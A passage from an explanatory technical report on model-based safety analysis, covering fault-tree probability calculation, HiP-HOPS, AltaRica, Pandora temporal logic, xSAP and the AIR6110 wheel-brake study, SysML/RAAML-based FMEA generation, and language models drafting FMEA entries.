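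Adding the cut sets errs on the safe side, because it counts cases in which several of them occur at once more than once. The error becomes large when failures are common: Ruijters and Stoelinga calculate that ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each add up to 1, although the true figure is 0.65. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, give a closer upper bound,

1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂) … (1 − Qₖ)

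where Q₁ to Qₖ are the probabilities of the cut sets. This would be exact if the cut sets were independent, but they usually have events in common.

A binary decision diagram allows an exact calculation by splitting the problem into cases that exclude one another, so their probabilities can be added. For missed braking, the cases are that P has occurred, that K has occurred without P, and that neither has occurred but both channels have failed in other ways. Their probabilities add up to 2.003 × 10⁻³. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both the diagram and the cut sets, since the diagram is faster and more precise for probabilities but the cut sets show engineers what to fix. They judge the cut-set result to be generally accurate to at least two significant figures, which is better than the failure data that go into it.

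Some events may have no suitable failure data. Walker and colleagues consider this kind of calculation applicable only to hardware. Engineers can estimate how fast a camera wears out from data on other cameras, but D is a neural network's failure to report an obstacle in a good image. The value of 10⁻³ for D is only a placeholder, and the tool would accept any other number.

### A ship's fuel system

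HiP-HOPS has found some use outside the University of Hull, which developed it and brought it to market with two software companies. In *HiP-HOPS*, the university reports more than 30 licences for the tool. In *Semi automatic failure analysis based on simulation models*, Hamann, Uhlig and colleagues applied it to a blow-out preventer for an undersea valve and generated the fault trees and FMEA tables for several top events in a single run.

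Papadopoulos and colleagues published a marine example with the ship classification society Germanischer Lloyd, using a simplified fuel oil system for a cargo ship. If the system fails, the engine stops and the ship may drift aground. The engineers annotated nine components, including pumps, filters, tanks and a heater, with costs and failure rates, then used the tool to decide which ones to duplicate.

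With one, two or three copies of each component, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible designs. A designer selected 12 of them by hand, and HiP-HOPS calculated the cost and unavailability of each. The designer then weighed the cost of the components against the expected cost of a grounding, which was the unavailability multiplied by the cost of losing the ship.

Next, the engineers used a genetic algorithm to search for better designs. The algorithm repeatedly combined and altered the most promising candidates, and HiP-HOPS evaluated each new one automatically. In a second search, the algorithm could also choose among three versions of each component.

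| Search | Cost of the best design | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| 12 designs selected by hand | 45,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Genetic algorithm, 19,683 possible designs | 43,000 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Genetic algorithm, about 20.7 billion possible designs | 41,529 | 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ |

The developers put the improvement in net benefit from the first design to the last at 17 per cent. The "best" designs became cheaper but also less reliable, because the algorithm selected for value for money.

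The first two results follow from the published component data. Doubling every component except the indicator filter and the viscosimeter (which measures how thick the fuel is) costs exactly 45,000. The two components that are not doubled have failure rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which add up to 3 × 10⁻⁶. The second design has one heater instead of two, which saves 2,000 but adds the heater's failure rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶. As in the braking system, single-point failures account for nearly all of the total failure rate.

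These sums use each failure rate directly as a probability, which assumes one hour of operation. The ranking of the designs depends on the period chosen. For one hour, at 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, leaving out the second heater saves money unless losing the ship costs more than about 300 million. Over 1,000 hours without repair, that threshold would fall to about 300,000, and the second heater would almost certainly be worth its price. The tool's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the engineers have to choose the period that fits the ship.

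## Models with states, behaviour and the order of failures

A second heater in the ship's fuel system could run all the time or stay off until the first fails. The basic HiP-HOPS annotations represent both arrangements the same way, with the ship losing its heating when both heaters have failed. The arrangements differ in practice because an idle heater wears less and something has to switch it on.

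The emergency brake's shared power supply is a single-point failure, so suppose the designers add a backup supply that stays off until a switch detects the loss of the main supply and starts it. If the main supply fails and the switch breaks a week later, the car still has power because the backup is already running. If the switch breaks first, the car loses power as soon as the main supply fails. An ordinary AND gate can't express that the danger depends on the order of the two failures.

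Some tools therefore start from a model of the states a component can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Engineers write this model, and a program computes which failures lead to which consequences.

### Guarded transition systems in AltaRica

AltaRica 3.0, the version of the language discussed here, translates every model into a guarded transition system. Prosvirnova and Rauzy, in *AltaRica 3.0 project*, define such a system as a combination of five things, ⟨V, E, T, A, ι⟩:

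- V is a set of variables. State variables record the condition of a component, such as whether a supply works. Flow variables carry what passes between components, such as power.
- E is a set of events, such as failures and repairs.
- T is a set of transitions, each with the form e: G → P. The event e can occur only while the guard G is true, and the action P then gives state variables new values.
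- A is the assertion, a set of instructions that calculate the flow variables from the state variables.
- ι gives every variable its initial or default value.

After each event the program carries out the action and then uses the assertion to recalculate the flows. Prosvirnova and Rauzy illustrate this with two pumps, one of which starts when the other fails. A similar model of the car's power supply needs three state variables (main, switch and backup) and three events:

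| Event | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| mainFails | main = WORKING | main := FAILED; if switch = READY then backup := WORKING |
| switchFails | switch = READY | switch := FAILED |
| backupFails | backup = WORKING | backup := FAILED |

At the start, the main supply is working, the switch is ready and the backup is stopped. The assertion has one line for the supply and one for each component that depends on it, such as the camera:

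- power := (main = WORKING) or (backup = WORKING)
- images := (camera = WORKING) and power

The guard on backupFails prevents it from occurring while the backup is off. Engineers call this cold standby. If they think an idle supply can also fail, they have to add a transition from STOPPED to FAILED.

Each event can also have a delay, which may be random. A constant failure rate corresponds to an exponentially distributed delay. Events with no delay occur as soon as their guards allow, and when several could occur, one is chosen according to their weights. Prosvirnova and Rauzy use such weights to model a spare pump that fails to start one time in a hundred.

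### Compiling the model into a fault tree

Prosvirnova and Rauzy give two reasons for turning such a model back into a fault tree. Some regulators require fault trees, and programs solve Boolean formulas much faster than models with states. Their compiler works in four steps:

1. It divides the model into parts that do not influence one another, plus a remainder of the assertion that connects them. The camera and the radar each form a part of their own. The main supply, switch and backup stay together, because the action of mainFails involves all three.
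2. For each part, it builds a graph of the states the part can reach. It starts from the initial state, tries every event whose guard is true, and repeats this from each new state. The power supply has seven reachable states, and in three of them the car has no power.
3. It turns each graph into formulas. For every state, it finds all the paths from the initial state, joins the events on each path by AND, adds a NOT for each event that does not occur on it, and joins the paths by OR. The formula for "no power" combines the formulas of the three states without power.
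4. It translates the rest of the assertion into formulas, which link the parts.

The division in the first step keeps the work manageable. Ten independent components with two states each have 1,024 joint states, but the compiler examines only 20 states if it takes the components one at a time.

For the power supply, the result simplifies to

mainFails AND (switchFails OR backupFails)

In the fault tree for missed braking, this expression takes the place of P. The single-point failure {P} disappears, and two pairs replace it.

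The compilation is exact if the outcome depends only on which events have occurred and not on their order. Prosvirnova and Rauzy point out that this holds for many practical models, but it does not hold for the power supply. The path "mainFails, switchFails" ends in a state with power and the path "switchFails, mainFails" ends in a state without it, yet the compilation turns both into the same conjunction. Adding NOT terms doesn't help, because the same events have occurred on both paths. Mahmud, Walker and Papadopoulos describe this problem with a very similar standby system in *Compositional synthesis of Temporal Fault Trees from State Machines*, and find it in the conversions of both AltaRica and AADL models.

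The effect on the car's probability of missed braking is small, because most of that probability comes from the brake controller's own failure. If each event again has a probability of 10⁻³, the compiled tree gives power loss a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct value is about half that, because the switch fails before the main supply in only half of the cases in which both fail, and the backup begins to age only once it is running. The probability of missed braking is about 1.005 × 10⁻³ with the correct value for power loss and 1.006 × 10⁻³ with the compiled tree.

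### Keeping the order: Pandora

Fault tree analysts have had a gate for ordered events since at least 1976. The Priority-AND is true only if its inputs occur in a given sequence. Walker and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, complain that the standard handbook never defined it precisely, for instance for events that happen at the same moment, and that some programs simply treat it as an ordinary AND when they look for cut sets. Their own logic, Pandora, has three gates:

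- Priority-AND, written A < B: both events occur, and A occurs first.
- Simultaneous-AND, written A & B: both events occur at the same moment.
- Priority-OR, written A | B: A occurs, and B occurs later or not at all.

Engineers can use these gates in annotations of the HiP-HOPS type. For the car's power supply, the expression is:

Omission-power = (switchFails < mainFails) OR (switchFails & mainFails) OR (mainFails < backupFails)

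Pandora has its own laws for simplifying such expressions. A < B and B < A contradict each other, so a program can delete any combination that contains both. If A < B, A & B and B < A all lead to the top event, the order makes no difference and the three reduce to A AND B. The result is a list of minimal cut sequences, the ordered counterpart of minimal cut sets. The laws assume that events are instantaneous and permanent, so they don't cover repairs.

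Walker and Papadopoulos test the logic on a system with two backups. Unit A does the work. A sensor, S1, starts unit B when A's output stops, and a second sensor, S2, starts unit C when B's output stops. Apart from two single-point failures at the system's input and output, ordinary fault tree analysis gives three cut sets: {A, S1}, {A, B, C} and {A, B, S2}. Taking order into account changes all of them:

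| Failures | What happens |
|---|---|
| A and S1 | The system fails only if S1 fails before A or at the same moment. Otherwise S1 has already started B. |
| B, then A | The system fails even if C and S2 are in order. B never ran, so S2 never detects that its output has stopped and never starts C. |
| A, then B | The system fails only if C also fails, or if S2 failed no later than B. |

The ordinary result is too pessimistic about the first sensor and too optimistic about the backups, since two failures can be enough where {A, B, C} suggests three. In a tree without NOT gates, replacing a Priority-AND with an AND can't make the system look safer, because the AND is true whenever the Priority-AND is. Walker and Papadopoulos conclude that the replacement can err in either direction, but the optimism in their example arises because the ordinary tree leaves out the possibility that B fails while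 it is idle. A compiler that explored the system's states would find the path "B, then A" and report {A, B} as a cut set, which is pessimistic because it drops the order. For a safety engineer, an annotation written without thinking about order is therefore a more serious risk than a compiler that discards the order.

Analyzing the order of failures can take a lot of computation. Even if no two events coincide, three events can occur in six orders and ten events in more than 3.6 million. Walker and Papadopoulos acknowledged in 2007 that large systems would need more efficient algorithms. Mahmud and colleagues partly address this by converting a small state machine for each component and simplifying the expressions before combining them. For the system with two backups, a single expression for the whole system initially produced 30 cut sequences, many of them redundant. The component-by-component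 method removed most of the redundancy along the way and produced seven. It also adds priority gates only where the order could affect the result.

Dynamic fault trees extend static ones with gates for spare parts, forced sequences and failures that trigger others. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses them for automated driving because static trees cannot faithfully represent cold standby.

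### What else AltaRica models can produce

A fault tree is one of several results that can be generated from a guarded transition system. *The AltaRica 3.0 Project for Model-Based Safety Assessment* (Prosvirnova, Batteux and colleagues, 2013) describes several programs that work from the same system and keep the order of events.

One program turns the graph of reachable states into a Markov chain, in which each transition has a rate, and calculates how likely the system is to be in each state. This requires constant rates, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model. To limit that number, the program builds only the states that most influence the result.

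Another program simulates random histories of the system and counts how often it fails. It accepts delays of any distribution, and in 2013 it could practically simulate several million histories. That is still a small number for very reliable systems, because a power loss with a probability of 10⁻⁶ would occur about once in a million histories. A step-by-step simulator lets engineers trigger events by hand to check whether the model behaves as they expect. In their paper on the compiler, Prosvirnova and Rauzy list generating critical event sequences as future work. Électricité de France's KB3 workbench, which uses a different language, Figaro, could already generate them.

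The language has changed mainly in how it calculates flows. The first version solved a set of constraints after every event, which took too much computing for industrial models. AltaRica Data-Flow, introduced in 2002, instead calculates flows in an order the compiler determines beforehand. This is faster, but it makes it hard to model loops, or pipes and circuits in which the flow can change direction. AltaRica 3.0 applies the assertion repeatedly until it can't assign any more flow variables, gives the rest their default values and checks that the result is consistent. A valve that needs four flow variables in Data-Flow needs only two in 3.0. Loops still need care, because if the default in the loop between the car's detector and its tracking unit is "no report", the model can produce no report even though nothing has failed.

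Most of the documented industrial use is of Data-Flow, which three commercial tools used in 2013, including Dassault Aviation's Cecilia OCAS. Prosvirnova and colleagues cite the certification of the flight controls of the Falcon 7X, a Dassault business jet, as a successful application, but only briefly and without explaining how much of the certification relied on the model. Mahmud and colleagues report that an AltaRica platform qualified as a validation tool in several aerospace projects, including Airbus civil aircraft programmes.

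### Injecting faults into a model of normal behaviour

In AltaRica, the engineer writes the failures into the model. xSAP, a platform from the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), starts from a model of how the system behaves when nothing is wrong. Engineers then choose faults from a library and specify where they can occur (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015, *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform*). The library contains faults such as an output that sticks at one value, takes random values or ramps down, and each can be permanent or sporadic. xSAP inserts the chosen faults and produces an extended model that covers both normal and faulty behaviour.

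A hydraulic valve in an aircraft brake is a simple example. In the normal model, outlet pressure equals inlet pressure if the valve has received a command, and is zero otherwise. The fault "failed closed" holds outlet pressure at zero. The tool computes the effect on the brakes from the rest of the model, so the engineer doesn't specify it.

To do so, xSAP uses model checking, which explores all the behaviour a model allows. In *Efficient Anytime Techniques for Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues describe a search that looks first for single faults that can lead to the top event, then for pairs, then for larger combinations. Each time the tool finds a cut set, it excludes all larger sets that contain it. It stops when it proves that no remaining combination can lead to the top event.

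Like the basic annotations, the search assumes that an additional fault never prevents a failure, which isn't always true. If the car's detector misses a pedestrian and the radar has failed, another fault that makes the radar processing unit report a false obstacle would stop the car by accident. Ignoring such cases makes the result pessimistic, which is usually acceptable. FBK also lists fault tree analysis without this assumption among xSAP's features.

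Analysing a model with states doesn't automatically show the order of failures. In this search, a cut set is any set of faults that occur at some point on a path to the top event. The main supply and the switch would form a cut set, just as they do in the compiled AltaRica model. When the sequence matters, Bittner and colleagues offer fault trees with Priority-AND gates and FMEA tables with ordered events. In a later extension, *Model-Based Safety Analysis of Mode Transitions*, Bozzano, Tonetta and Vozarova (2020) trace each change in a system's mode of operation to a combination of faults and recovery actions. They tried the method on the control unit of a power steering system.

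### The aircraft wheel-brake study

The most detailed test of this approach used an example from AIR6110, a report by the aerospace standards body SAE. The report follows the design of a wheel brake for an imaginary airliner through four versions. The brake acts on eight wheels and has two hydraulic circuits and an emergency pressure reservoir, called an accumulator. In *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) worked with Boeing engineers to rebuild all four versions as formal models.

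The model of the final version contains 169 component instances of 30 types. Applying 33 kinds of failure wherever they could occur gave 261 possible faults. To keep the model small, the researchers limited hydraulic pressure to whole numbers from 0 to 10, treated each wheel as either rolling or stopped, and gave the accumulator an unlimited supply of pressure.

The study found a flaw in the second version of the design. The accumulator sits downstream of the valve that selects the hydraulic circuit, so an accumulator fault can make the aircraft brake unintentionally. AIR6110 mentions the problem only for the third version, after comparing control systems on the flawed design. The researchers added a fifth version to show that engineers could have corrected the flaw earlier. They found it by checking whether the model met its basic requirements, before they generated any fault trees.

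They then ran the fault tree generator 3,150 times, for 15 properties of five designs, with seven selections of faults and six limits on the size of the cut sets. It finished 3,089 times and exceeded the limit of ten hours in the other 61 runs. Small trees took seconds, while trees with thousands of cut sets took minutes or hours. These are some of the results for the final design:

| Top event | Probability | Single faults | Pairs | Triples | Sets of four |
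|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking | 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 | 6 | 627 | 629 |
| Unwanted braking of all wheels | 2.50 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Undetected unwanted braking of one wheel | 1.20 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 | 12 | 2,596 | 0 |

The high completion rate is due in large part to the limits. With all 261 faults and no limit on the size of the cut sets, the tool finished for 10 of the final design's 15 properties. The first two rows of the table are among the five it did not finish, so the probabilities in those rows are lower bounds.

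The fault trees for the second and third designs are identical, although the third design combines two separate control units into one unit with two channels. The model treats the channels as independent in both cases. Bozzano and colleagues acknowledge that the combined unit could, in rare situations, lose both channels at once, but leave that analysis for later.

### Annotations or behaviour models

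Sharvia and Papadopoulos, in *Integrating Model Checking with HiP-HOPS in Model-Based Safety Analysis*, argue for static annotations because engineers can add them to an early sketch of a system, while the formal models that model checkers need usually appear only once the design is mature. Engineers also have to write these models in the checker's own language. The fault trees that model checking produces tend to be flat lists of cut sets that don't show how a failure spreads, and an exhaustive search may be infeasible for larger systems. They concede that static analyses ignore changes of state and therefore can't capture dynamic behaviour accurately.

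Behaviour models are clearly more expressive than models of the HiP-HOPS type. Prosvirnova and Rauzy point out that guarded transition systems include the HiP-HOPS type as a special case, and that their compiler handles this case very efficiently. An engineer can therefore use states only where a component needs them.

The comparison of effort is less clear, and the wheel-brake study gives run times but no working hours. A behaviour model takes more work at the start, but engineers then don't have to derive the effects of each failure by hand. If the car's controller changed from braking on either report to braking only on both, xSAP would recalculate the effects from the new rule, whereas a HiP-HOPS user would have to remember to replace the AND in the annotation. AltaRica lies between the two, because its models are usually separate from the design and engineers have to keep them up to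 date.

Behaviour models can be wrong too. AIR6110 leaves out information that readers are expected to know, and the researchers needed specialists to fill the gaps. The learned obstacle detector would be even harder to model, because its exact normal behaviour is that of the whole neural network, which is far too large for this kind of model. Engineers would have to replace the network with a simple rule, such as "report an obstacle if the image contains one", and then decide how the detector can fail. This would take much the same judgement as the annotation.

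Some older objections to the speed of this search no longer hold. Early versions stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams, the structure that fault tree programs use for exact probabilities. Bozzano and colleagues compared that method with a new one on 94 aerospace test cases, with a limit of one hour each. The old method solved 5 cases and the new one solved 72. The new method builds on IC3, an algorithm that proves properties without following every behaviour step by step. It solved all 58 cases from an air traffic control system but only 6 of the 28 wheel-brake cases. For unfinished cases, it gives upper and lower bounds on the probability. The bounds for the loss of all wheel braking agreed to five significant figures after 97 seconds.

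The trees can also follow the structure of the system instead of being flat. In the wheel-brake study, the researchers gave each component a contract, a formal statement of what it guarantees and under which conditions. They generated the trees from these contracts in a few minutes, even with all faults included. However, these trees overstate the ways in which the system can fail, and the researchers could not yet measure by how much.

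Loops are no longer a decisive weakness of simple failure propagation models. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues analyse them with answer set programming in *Analysis of Cyclic Fault Propagation via ASP* (2022). This form of logic programming excludes conclusions supported only by themselves, such as the circular omissions in the car's tracking loop. The method was significantly faster than an earlier one for the same problem. Static annotations are still faster for most systems without loops, since HiP-HOPS usually needs only seconds.

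Sharvia and Papadopoulos suggest using both HiP-HOPS and model checking. Engineers first annotate an early design, generate the fault trees and FMEA with HiP-HOPS, and improve the design until the results are satisfactory. They then use the FMEA to build a state machine of the system's normal, degraded and failed modes, and check it with the model checker NuSMV. This check can reveal errors in how the system reacts to a failure, such as a switch that starts the backup too late. But the failures in the state machine come from the FMEA, so a failure the engineers forgot to annotate is likely to be missing from both analyses.

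## Safety annotations in SysML and who writes them

HiP-HOPS and AltaRica need models that their own programs can read. Many companies already describe their systems in SysML, the Systems Modeling Language, so researchers and software vendors have tried to generate FMEA tables and fault trees from those models. *Systems Modeling Language (SysML)*, the standard published by an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG), defines SysML as a general-purpose language for systems that may include hardware, software, people and procedures.

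In a SysML model, a block definition diagram lists the types of component and their parts, and an internal block diagram shows how the parts connect through their ports. State machines and activity diagrams describe behaviour.

### What a structure diagram leaves out

An internal block diagram of the emergency brake would show two obstacle reports entering the brake controller. The diagram would look the same whether the controller brakes on either report or requires both, even though the two designs would have contradictory FMEA tables.

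Similarly, the connection between the camera and the learned detector lets a program conclude that a camera fault might affect the detector, but not whether a blank image leads to a missing report, a false report or an error message.

Biggs, Armonas and colleagues (2019) conclude in *OMG standard for integrating safety and reliability analysis into MBSE* (model-based systems engineering) that SysML is a good basis for recording requirements and architecture but lacks constructs for safety and reliability information. Engineers can add this information to the model's blocks for a plug-in or script to read. They can also translate the model into a language made for safety analysis, or describe normal behaviour precisely enough for a program to derive the effects of failures.

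*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) reviews how researchers combine FMEA and two related methods with system models. It found no universally established framework. In some of the work, engineers draw failures into ordinary SysML diagrams by hand, and no program produces a table.

### From an annotated block to a spreadsheet row

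Koundinya, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *FMEA Representation in MBSE for Aerospace Systems*, describe a simple version of the annotation approach for the fan of an aircraft engine. They use Capella, an open-source tool whose language closely resembles SysML. A crack in a fan blade gets into the spreadsheet in four steps:

1. An engineer draws a state machine for the fan blade, adds a mode for the crack and sets its property "IsFailureMode" to true.
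2. On the transition into this mode, the engineer enters the causes: fatigue, damage from foreign objects and manufacturing defects.
3. The engineer attaches text for the effects on the blade, the compressor and the engine, a mitigation, and ratings from 1 to 10. The sample ratings are 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection, where a higher detection rating means that the fault is harder to detect.
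4. A Python script searches the components' state machines for modes with the "IsFailureMode" property, copies the entries into columns and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number of 108.

The script calculates only the multiplication in this row. An engineer typed in the engine-level effect, a possible uncontained failure, and the script does not trace the crack through the model. Keeping the entries next to the design makes them easier to find and update, but if the designers strengthen the engine casing, the listed effect stays the same until someone edits it.

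The risk priority number also needs human judgement. In illustrative sample data from Koundinya and colleagues, a burst fan disc gets 10 × 1 × 6 = 60 and a deformed disc gets 7 × 4 × 3 = 84. The deformed disc ranks higher, although a burst disc destroys the engine.

*Use of SysML for the Creation of FMEAs* (2019), a conference presentation, describes a plug-in that works out the later effects itself. It is a Java program for Cameo Systems Modeler, a commercial SysML tool. Engineers represent failure modes as ports on a component's block and link incoming failures to outgoing ones. For the car's camera, they would link "no power" to "no images". They then connect each component's outgoing failures to its neighbours' incoming failures in an internal block diagram. The plug-in follows these links from each original failure to its end effects and writes an Excel file with six worksheets. The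 main worksheet has one row per path, listing the cause, the steps in between, the end effect and any detection or mitigation on the way.

Engineers therefore only have to describe what a failure does inside a component and to its nearest neighbours. For a water supply with a pump, a valve and a computer that hackers might attack, the plug-in listed 1,110 paths, where a conventional manual table would have had 37 rows. The list is longer mostly because the plug-in separates causes and routes that a manual table would combine in one row. This helps engineers see where on a path the system first detects a failure.

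Redundancy is harder to represent as a set of paths. The presentation explains how one incoming failure can lead to several outgoing ones, but not how to combine two incoming failures with AND. In the braking system, if an engineer linked a missing camera report to missed braking, the table would wrongly show that a broken camera is enough to prevent braking. If the engineer left out both this link and the matching one for the radar, the table would not show that a failure of the shared power supply is enough.

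### Translating SysML into a safety language

A safety language can handle such combinations. Hecht, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Creation of Failure Modes and Effects Analyses from SysML*, used one, AltaRica, to analyse a SysML model of a simple system with a sensor, a processor and an actuator. As Shefa and Topcu explain, Cameo and similar tools do not support AltaRica, so the researchers' software exports the model as text and converts it. Another program then runs the AltaRica engine to simulate the state changes and collects the results for the FMEA.

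Girard and colleagues used a similar approach in 2020 with smartIflow, another safety analysis language that describes components as state machines. *An MBSE Driven Framework for Automated Generation of RAM Risk Models* (Wang, Russell and Niculita, 2026) describes a workflow that generates both FMEA tables and fault trees from SysML.

Translation lets designers keep working in SysML while safety engineers use a specialised program. But it creates a second model, and Shefa and Topcu warn that the conversion can lose information, so someone has to compare the two models. Suppose the SysML model includes a short delay before the car's backup power supply starts. If the translator ignores the delay, the analysis will not show that the car briefly loses both sensors.

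### Deriving effects from state machines and control charts

The third approach resembles xSAP's, in which the tool computes the effects of a fault from a model of normal behaviour. Researchers at Siemens have applied the idea to diagrams that engineers already use. *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues, 2020) models a fire alarm with three detectors, three cables and a controller. Each component has a normal state and a few failure states, described by a state machine in UML, the software modelling language from which the original SysML developed. A detector, for instance, can miss a fire, raise a false alarm or report an internal fault.

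The analyst defines the top event by choosing states at the system's boundary, such as a fire at the inputs and the signal "no alarm" at the output. The program works backwards from the output and ignores failure states that cannot contribute to the top event. If the controller raises the alarm unless all three detectors signal "no alarm", the system misses a fire only when all three detectors miss it. If the controller follows the majority, the system misses a fire when any two detectors miss it. The researchers changed only the rule for the controller's normal behavior, and the program derived the new fault tree.

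The result still depends on how the analyst defines the top event. The fire alarm's controller has a failure state in which it sends no output. The published fault tree for a missed fire omits this state because its top event is the signal "no alarm", not the absence of a signal. Unless the receiving equipment treats the absence of a signal as an alarm, the analyst should select both.

Zeller, Höfig and Schwinn (2021), in *ArChes*, start from continuous function charts, which engineers use to program industrial controllers by connecting ready-made blocks such as comparisons and logic gates. The tool derives each signal's possible failure types from its data type. A true-or-false signal can give a false positive or a false negative, and a number can be too high or too low. Either kind of signal can also be missing, unwanted, early or late.

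A block type's rules relate failures at the block's output to failures at its inputs. For a block that checks whether a number is at or below a limit, a number that is too low causes a false positive. The tool connects these rules along the chart to form a component fault tree. If a block has no rules, the tool assumes the worst case, that any input failure can cause any output failure.

Zeller and colleagues write that the analysis needs no additional manual effort. This is true of each new chart, but someone first has to write the rules for each type of block. The published rules for an AND block appear to contain a mistake. They attribute a false negative at the output to false positives at the inputs, but an AND block wrongly outputs "false" when one of its inputs is wrongly false. This may be a misprint, but in a library such a rule would put the wrong cause into every fault tree that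 includes the block.

### RAAML, a shared vocabulary for safety information

These methods record failures in different ways, so an annotated model is hard to reuse in another tool. In 2016 an OMG group began work on a common standard. By 2019 the group's members included Ford, Rolls-Royce and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The group produced the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML), which extends SysML with libraries of ready-made elements and with profiles, which are sets of labels and properties that engineers can attach to a model.

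Biggs and colleagues explain that the central concept is a "situation", such as a fire in a ship's engine compartment. Failure modes, causes and effects are kinds of situation. One type of link connects a situation to the part of the system it concerns, and others record how engineers detect, prevent or mitigate it. In the braking model, D, the learned detector's failure to report an obstacle, would be an element linked to the detector's block. Engineers could use the same element in both an FMEA and a fault tree, so the two would stay consistent.

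SysML can also contain formulas, so a standard SysML tool can calculate risk priority numbers and fault tree probabilities from values that engineers enter. *Systematic Risk Analysis* (2025), by Pepper, Arifin and colleagues at Ford and the software company Dassault Systèmes, demonstrates this with a car's braking system. The paper uses scales of 1 to 4 for severity and 1 to 5 for occurrence and detection, so the highest possible risk priority number is 100. A failure of the function "stop vehicle" gets 80, which is high on this scale but would be low on the aircraft fan's scale, which ends at 1,000.

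Pepper and colleagues recommend downshifting the transmission as an additional way to slow the car. With this option in the fault tree, the calculated probability meets the requirement. They then carry the change through the rest of the architecture model. RAAML keeps the fault tree and the architecture linked, but engineers build both in this workflow.

OMG published RAAML 1.0 in April 2023 and version 1.1 in December 2025. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) is a beta of version 1.2, dated September 2026. It covers FMEA, fault trees and several other methods, and includes a package for functional hazard analysis, which Shefa and Topcu found missing in 2025.

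### SysML v2 and its safety libraries

OMG's *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025) announced version 2 of SysML in July, after seven years of work, and the formal specification followed in September. Engineers can now write a model as text as well as draw it. For example, the line "connect supply.powerOut to camera.powerIn" could connect the car's power supply to its camera. Other programs can read and update the model through a standard interface, so the developer of an FMEA generator no longer has to write a separate plug-in for each vendor's tool.

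Organisations are still moving from SysML version 1 to version 2. *Systems Modeling Language Version 2 Transition Guidance* (2026), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, advises defence programmes to plan the transition, learn the text notation and run a pilot. OMG (2026) launched certification exams for version 2 in June and expects version 1 to remain in use for several years.

Safety libraries for SysML v2 are at an early stage. The standard libraries listed by OMG (2025) include one for cause and effect but none specifically for FMEA or fault trees. *Open-Source SysML v2 Library for the System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ahlbrecht, Durak and Wagner, 2025) describes safety libraries for SysML v2 as still unexplored and presents one for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a different hazard analysis method. The research company Galois and its partners have released a library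 that brings AADL concepts into SysML v2.

RAAML is not yet fully adapted to SysML version 2. Its 1.2 beta still consists of profiles and libraries in the file format of the older, UML-based SysML. In 2025 Pepper and colleagues listed integrating RAAML with version 2 as future work.

Wang and colleagues defined rules that convert part of SysML v2 into RAAML. Each part becomes an item, each connection a dependency and each flow a path along which failures can spread. They tried the rules on an underwater vehicle with its control rack, power supply and cable, and added failure rates and repair times separately. They report that modelling the system's reliability, availability and maintainability this way took 34 to 55 per cent fewer working hours than building the models from design documents.

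The conversion rules show where failures could spread but not how those failures affect the components they reach. For the emergency brake, the rules would produce paths from the power supply through both sensors to the controller, but they would not show that the controller needs a report from only one sensor.

### What engineers still supply

Four of these methods divide the work between engineers and software as follows:

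| Information | Script for Capella | Plug-in for Cameo | UML state machines | Function charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer | Tool, from signal types |
| Effect on the next component | Engineer | Engineer | Tool, from normal behaviour | Tool, from rules for each type of block |
| Effect on the system | Engineer | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Severity and detection | Engineer | Engineer | Not included | Not included |

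Automation is most useful for working out system effects, because this requires tracing many connections. Failure modes usually have to come from people who know the component, although engineers can store them in a library. Severity and detection ratings depend largely on facts outside the architecture model. The severity of missed braking depends on the car's speed and what is in front of it, and a detection rating depends on the company's tests and inspections.

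Commercial tools also rely on engineers' knowledge. In the worksheets described in Ansys' *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, the SysML model determines which elements appear and how they are arranged. The worksheets list each element's potential failures, with their immediate causes and effects.

Shefa and Topcu conclude that all the approaches still require significant human effort, although their comparison table shows that translation into a safety language and the built-in RAAML package need no human supervision to generate results. For translation, both statements can be true, because the program runs by itself but engineers enter the failure behaviour beforehand and check the results afterwards. For RAAML, the table understates the human work, since engineers fill in the failure modes, effects and ratings themselves.

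Other methods in the review explicitly divide the work. In one, engineers add failure modes, rates and severities to a SysML model, and a Python program generates a preliminary FMEA and fault tree. Safety experts then revise and complete the FMEA.

### Drafts from language models

Language models can draft the entries that other tools leave to engineers. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave general-purpose models architecture diagrams of several automotive systems. The models identified the components and signals, classified the components, and drafted a complete FMEA form with failure modes, causes and ratings. The prompts narrowed the task to reduce invented content. The researchers compared the results with reference answers validated by experts with more than 12 years' experience in functional safety.

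The models extracted signals and classified components with 92 per cent accuracy. Their ratings for severity, occurrence and detection were 70 to 90 per cent accurate. The models did worse with complex or badly drawn diagrams and could not reliably devise new detection measures, so the method has a person check the drafts.

These headline figures cover reading the diagram and assigning the ratings, but not whether the failure modes and effects are right or complete. Small reading errors can also matter a lot. If a language model had an independent 92 per cent chance of reading each of the braking system's six internal connections correctly, it would get all six right only about 61 per cent of the time. If it missed the line from the power supply to the radar, the draft would probably not show that one power fault disables both channels. Language models have improved since the study appeared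 in April 2026, so its percentages are probably out of date.

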